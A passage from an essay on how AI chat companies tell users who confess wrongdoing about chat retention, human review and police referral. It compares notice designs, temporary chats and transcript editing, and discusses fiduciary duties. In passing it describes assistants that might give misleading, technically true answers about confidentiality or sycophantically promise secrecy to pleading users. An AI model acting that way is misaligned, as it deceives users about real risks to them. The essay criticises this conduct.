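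The pupils were only imagining a visit, and the exceptions to a doctor's confidentiality frighten a teenager with a drug problem less than a police referral frightens a man who hits his wife. Yi-Chieh Lee, Naomi Yamashita and Yun Huang studied real disclosures in *Designing a Chatbot as a Mediator for Promoting Deep Self-Disclosure to a Real Mental Health Professional* (2020). After 47 people had used a chatbot for a few weeks, the researchers introduced them to a mental health professional and asked whether they would share what they had written. Participants could add to their answers, edit them or delete parts before sharing, and some did. Participants' answers to the chatbot were about as deep in the week after sharing as in the week before, although they now knew about the human reader.

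This is encouraging, but the study was small and could have missed a moderate drop. The participants also had weeks to get used to the chatbot, and the reader was there to help them. If a notice mentions only "human reviewers", people have to guess whether the reader is more like a counsellor or a police officer, so the company should explain who reads chats and why.

### When to tell them

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start, unless that is not feasible or would do harm, and again when circumstances change. AI companies could do something similar in several ways.

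| Design | When the user sees it | What it can explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Before signing up, if they open them | Everything the company may do | Few people read them |
| Notice at first use | Before the first message | Who can read chats, and when the company may call the police | Easy to forget by the time it matters |
| Notice when a chat turns sensitive | When the user starts to describe harm | The same, plus where to find confidential help | The first admission may already have reached the company |
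| Temporary chat | When the user chooses it | What the assistant will forget | "Temporary" sounds like "private" |
| Review or editing | After the conversation | Which details could identify someone | The company already has the original |

Even a user who reads the terms may learn little. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to flagged conversations that it does not report. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, found that none of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek named anyone on its website who was accountable for responsible AI. A user with a complaint would therefore not know whom to contact.

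*AI Accomplices?*, a later paper by the same two researchers, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. Users should not need a research paper to find out how a company handles a threat. A few sentences would be enough for most of them. The proposal summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* would almost fit on a phone screen. Under it, companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after human review, and use their own discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal. Some people in crisis might be directed to 988, the American crisis line.

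A notice at first use is unlikely to feel like an accusation, because most new users have nothing to confess yet. But a user who reads it in January while looking for a recipe may have forgotten it by June, when he wants to talk about his wife. A reminder at that point would be more useful, if the software can recognise that he is about to disclose something.

Recognising an admission of wrongdoing is harder than recognising a telephone number. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) lists the details that trigger a privacy panel: a person's name, birth date, social security number, street address, email address or telephone number. This appears to be the same panel that made ten computer science students more careful. It also has shortcuts for turning off memory and opting out of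 training.

The sentence "I hit my son last night" contains none of those six kinds of detail, so the panel would not appear. If the user typed his son's name, the panel would appear. He might then replace "Daniel" with "Arron" and feel safer, but the company could still connect the confession to his account. To detect the confession, software would have to analyze what the sentence means, and it would sometimes interrupt people who were writing fiction or describing what someone else had done.

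The check should ideally run on the user's device before the message leaves it. If it runs on the company's servers, the company receives the draft even if the user decides not to send it.

The wording of the reminder matters too. "This message may be reported to the police" sounds like a threat, and for most messages it would exaggerate the risk. For the father, the assistant could write, "Before you go on, you should know that staff may read this chat, and may contact the police if they think someone is in serious danger. You can still talk to me about it." Researchers could randomly assign the two versions to people discussing something mildly shameful and measure how many carry on.

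In an emergency, the assistant should delay the reminder. If a user writes that he is on his way to hurt his former partner, the assistant should begin by trying to get him to stop. The delay is easier to defend if he saw a clear notice when he first used the product. If he asks about privacy, however, the assistant should answer immediately.

### Temporary chats and second thoughts

A temporary chat usually stays out of the user's visible history and the assistant's memory. That is roughly enough for a user who doesn't want his wife to find an embarrassing question about a rash when she borrows his laptop. But when OpenAI introduced the feature for ChatGPT in 2024, it said it might still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Staff could read a threat and call the police in that time, so a user hiding from the police may get much less privacy than he expects.

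Even a promise to delete has exceptions. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had opposed the order, but someone who deleted a confession that June could not have relied on the company's usual 30-day limit for deleting chats. The obligation to keep new chats ended in September. A better label than "temporary" would be "not shown in your history", with the retention period and the exceptions beside it.

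Editing gives people a chance to reconsider after they have calmed down. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview people about using AI in job interviews, which some employers would consider cheating. They randomly divided 188 people into three groups. One group's answers went straight to the researchers. The other two groups knew beforehand that they could edit their transcripts at the end, one unaided and the other with suggestions from an AI. The AI highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, such as a label for a name or "young adult" for "18 years old".

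The AI's suggestions significantly reduced the amount of identifying information and left the answers about as relevant and clear. Editing without the AI was less reliable, because some people elaborated on their answers and disclosed something new. All three groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, even though people who had the AI's help had protected themselves better. A company therefore can't judge a privacy tool by asking users whether they feel protected.

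Editing works well in an interview because the researchers can wait for the final version. An assistant needs the original words to answer, so the company has received them by the end of the conversation. Removing "Daniel" from the transcript afterwards protects the boy's identity only if the company also changes its own copies.

The tool would be more useful when a user wants to show the conversation to someone else. He might remove his children's names before sending a transcript to a counsellor, as some people in Lee's study edited their answers. A company should not advertise editing as protection from the police, since somebody who deletes a chat because he expects an investigation may be destroying evidence.

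### "Will you tell anyone?"

Many users will learn about confidentiality by asking the assistant. The driver who hit a cyclist might type, "If I tell you something, will you tell anyone?" The assistant cannot contact anybody from an ordinary chat, but the company that runs it can.

"No, this stays between us" would be false. "I can't contact anyone" would be true but misleading, because the driver wants to know what could happen to him and probably does not care whether the software or an employee reports him. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not create false impressions through technically true statements such as this one. "I might have to report you" would wrongly imply that the assistant itself can report him.

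A better answer would be:

> I can't contact anyone from this chat. But the company that runs me may keep a copy, and its staff may read it. They may tell the police if they think someone is in serious danger, and a court can order the company to hand over the copy. I might not know if either happened. Is anyone in danger now?

The assistant should also tell the driver that a criminal lawyer can offer confidentiality that it cannot. It should give this answer before he tells his story, because advice to see a lawyer is less useful once he has typed out the details. If memory is on, it should mention that the story may come up in later chats. An assistant that can send emails would need a different first sentence, such as "I won't contact anyone unless you ask me to", which it should say only if the developer has made sure it is true.

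The driver may then ask how likely a report is. The assistant could explain that its company reports few users, but it should not present this as the risk for someone who has confessed to a crime. If a user who has threatened his brother asks which words would trigger a report, the assistant should refuse to say, because the answer could help him hide a plan. Companies can explain who reads chats without publishing instructions for avoiding detection.

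An assistant may get all this wrong if it has to work out the answer for itself. For their earlier paper, Aaronson and Moreno put the same five questions to older and newer chatbots from four companies, including whether the chatbot shared conversations with third parties. They warn that chatbots are not designed to provide verified information about their own systems. Answers can also change between versions. Asked what responsibilities AI systems have towards users, Gemini 2.5 gave an answer that placed responsibility on the systems themselves, while Gemini 3's answer placed it on developers and organisations. A new version could also give a different answer about confidentiality, even if the company's policy stayed the same.

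The developer should write the facts down, supply them to the model with each conversation, and update them whenever the policy changes. It should also test the answer with differently worded questions, including ones from frightened users who plead for a promise of secrecy, because a sycophantic assistant might give in. Companies also have a financial reason to do this, because a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable when its chatbot misinformed a customer.

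### Should an assistant be loyal to its user?

Some people want to make the reassuring answer true. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that assistants should meet the standard of a fiduciary, someone legally required to act in another person's interests, such as a doctor or lawyer. Companies design assistants to seem attentive and knowledgeable, so users treat them as advisers. In Erickson's view, this creates duties of care and loyalty. The usual objection is that an assistant is a tool and cannot be loyal. Erickson answers that the duty could fall on the company instead.

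A fiduciary duty would protect users who confess. The company could not sell a carer's admission of theft to a firm that screens job applicants, or use it to show him adverts for expensive loans. The company would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as Anthropic's when it assessed a threat against its own chief executive. It might have to warn users that such conflicts could arise, or ask an outsider to review those cases.

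The duty would protect users least from the police. Erickson would let a fiduciary assistant share information without the user's permission in extraordinary circumstances, such as criminal investigations. That exception covers what the driver fears, though it hardly matters to someone asking about a rash.

Confidentiality has exceptions for human advisers as well. Sam Altman has compared conversations with AI to therapy, but the law professor Ryan Calo objects in the Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) that confidentiality does not necessarily apply when harm is pending. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that a therapist who warns a victim is acting against a professional duty to the patient. That conflict gives the therapist a reason to hesitate. According to VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*,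 American AI companies operate under much weaker confidentiality rules, so they have less reason to hesitate before reporting someone. A fiduciary duty would give them a reason similar to the therapist's.

The strongest objection is that a company cannot keep a promise of loyalty to users when its other obligations and its business conflict with that promise. Lina Khan and David Pozen made this argument in 2019 against Jack Balkin's earlier proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a firm that earns money from users' attention or data has an ongoing reason to put users' interests second. An AI company can also change its terms, and it has to obey court orders.

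Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could have made similar complaints, yet they operate under fiduciary duties. This is a fair answer to companies that call such duties impossible. But the law, not the firm, decides what a lawyer must keep secret. An assistant's promise would need comparable support, such as the limits Robbins proposes on keeping and using sensitive chats, a published standard for referrals, and penalties for breaking them. Without these, describing an assistant as loyal would probably lead more people to confess, mistakenly believing they had a lawyer's protection.

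Erickson also suggests that the assistant ask about privacy at the start of each conversation and offer messages that disappear after a set time. Asking openly would be better than hiding the choice in a settings menu, although people might soon click through a question they saw every day. Another danger is that a feeling of control can lead people to reveal more, as it did with the students who ticked a box to allow publication of their answers. If the driver chooses disappearing messages, he should be told before he starts typing whether the company's copy disappears too.
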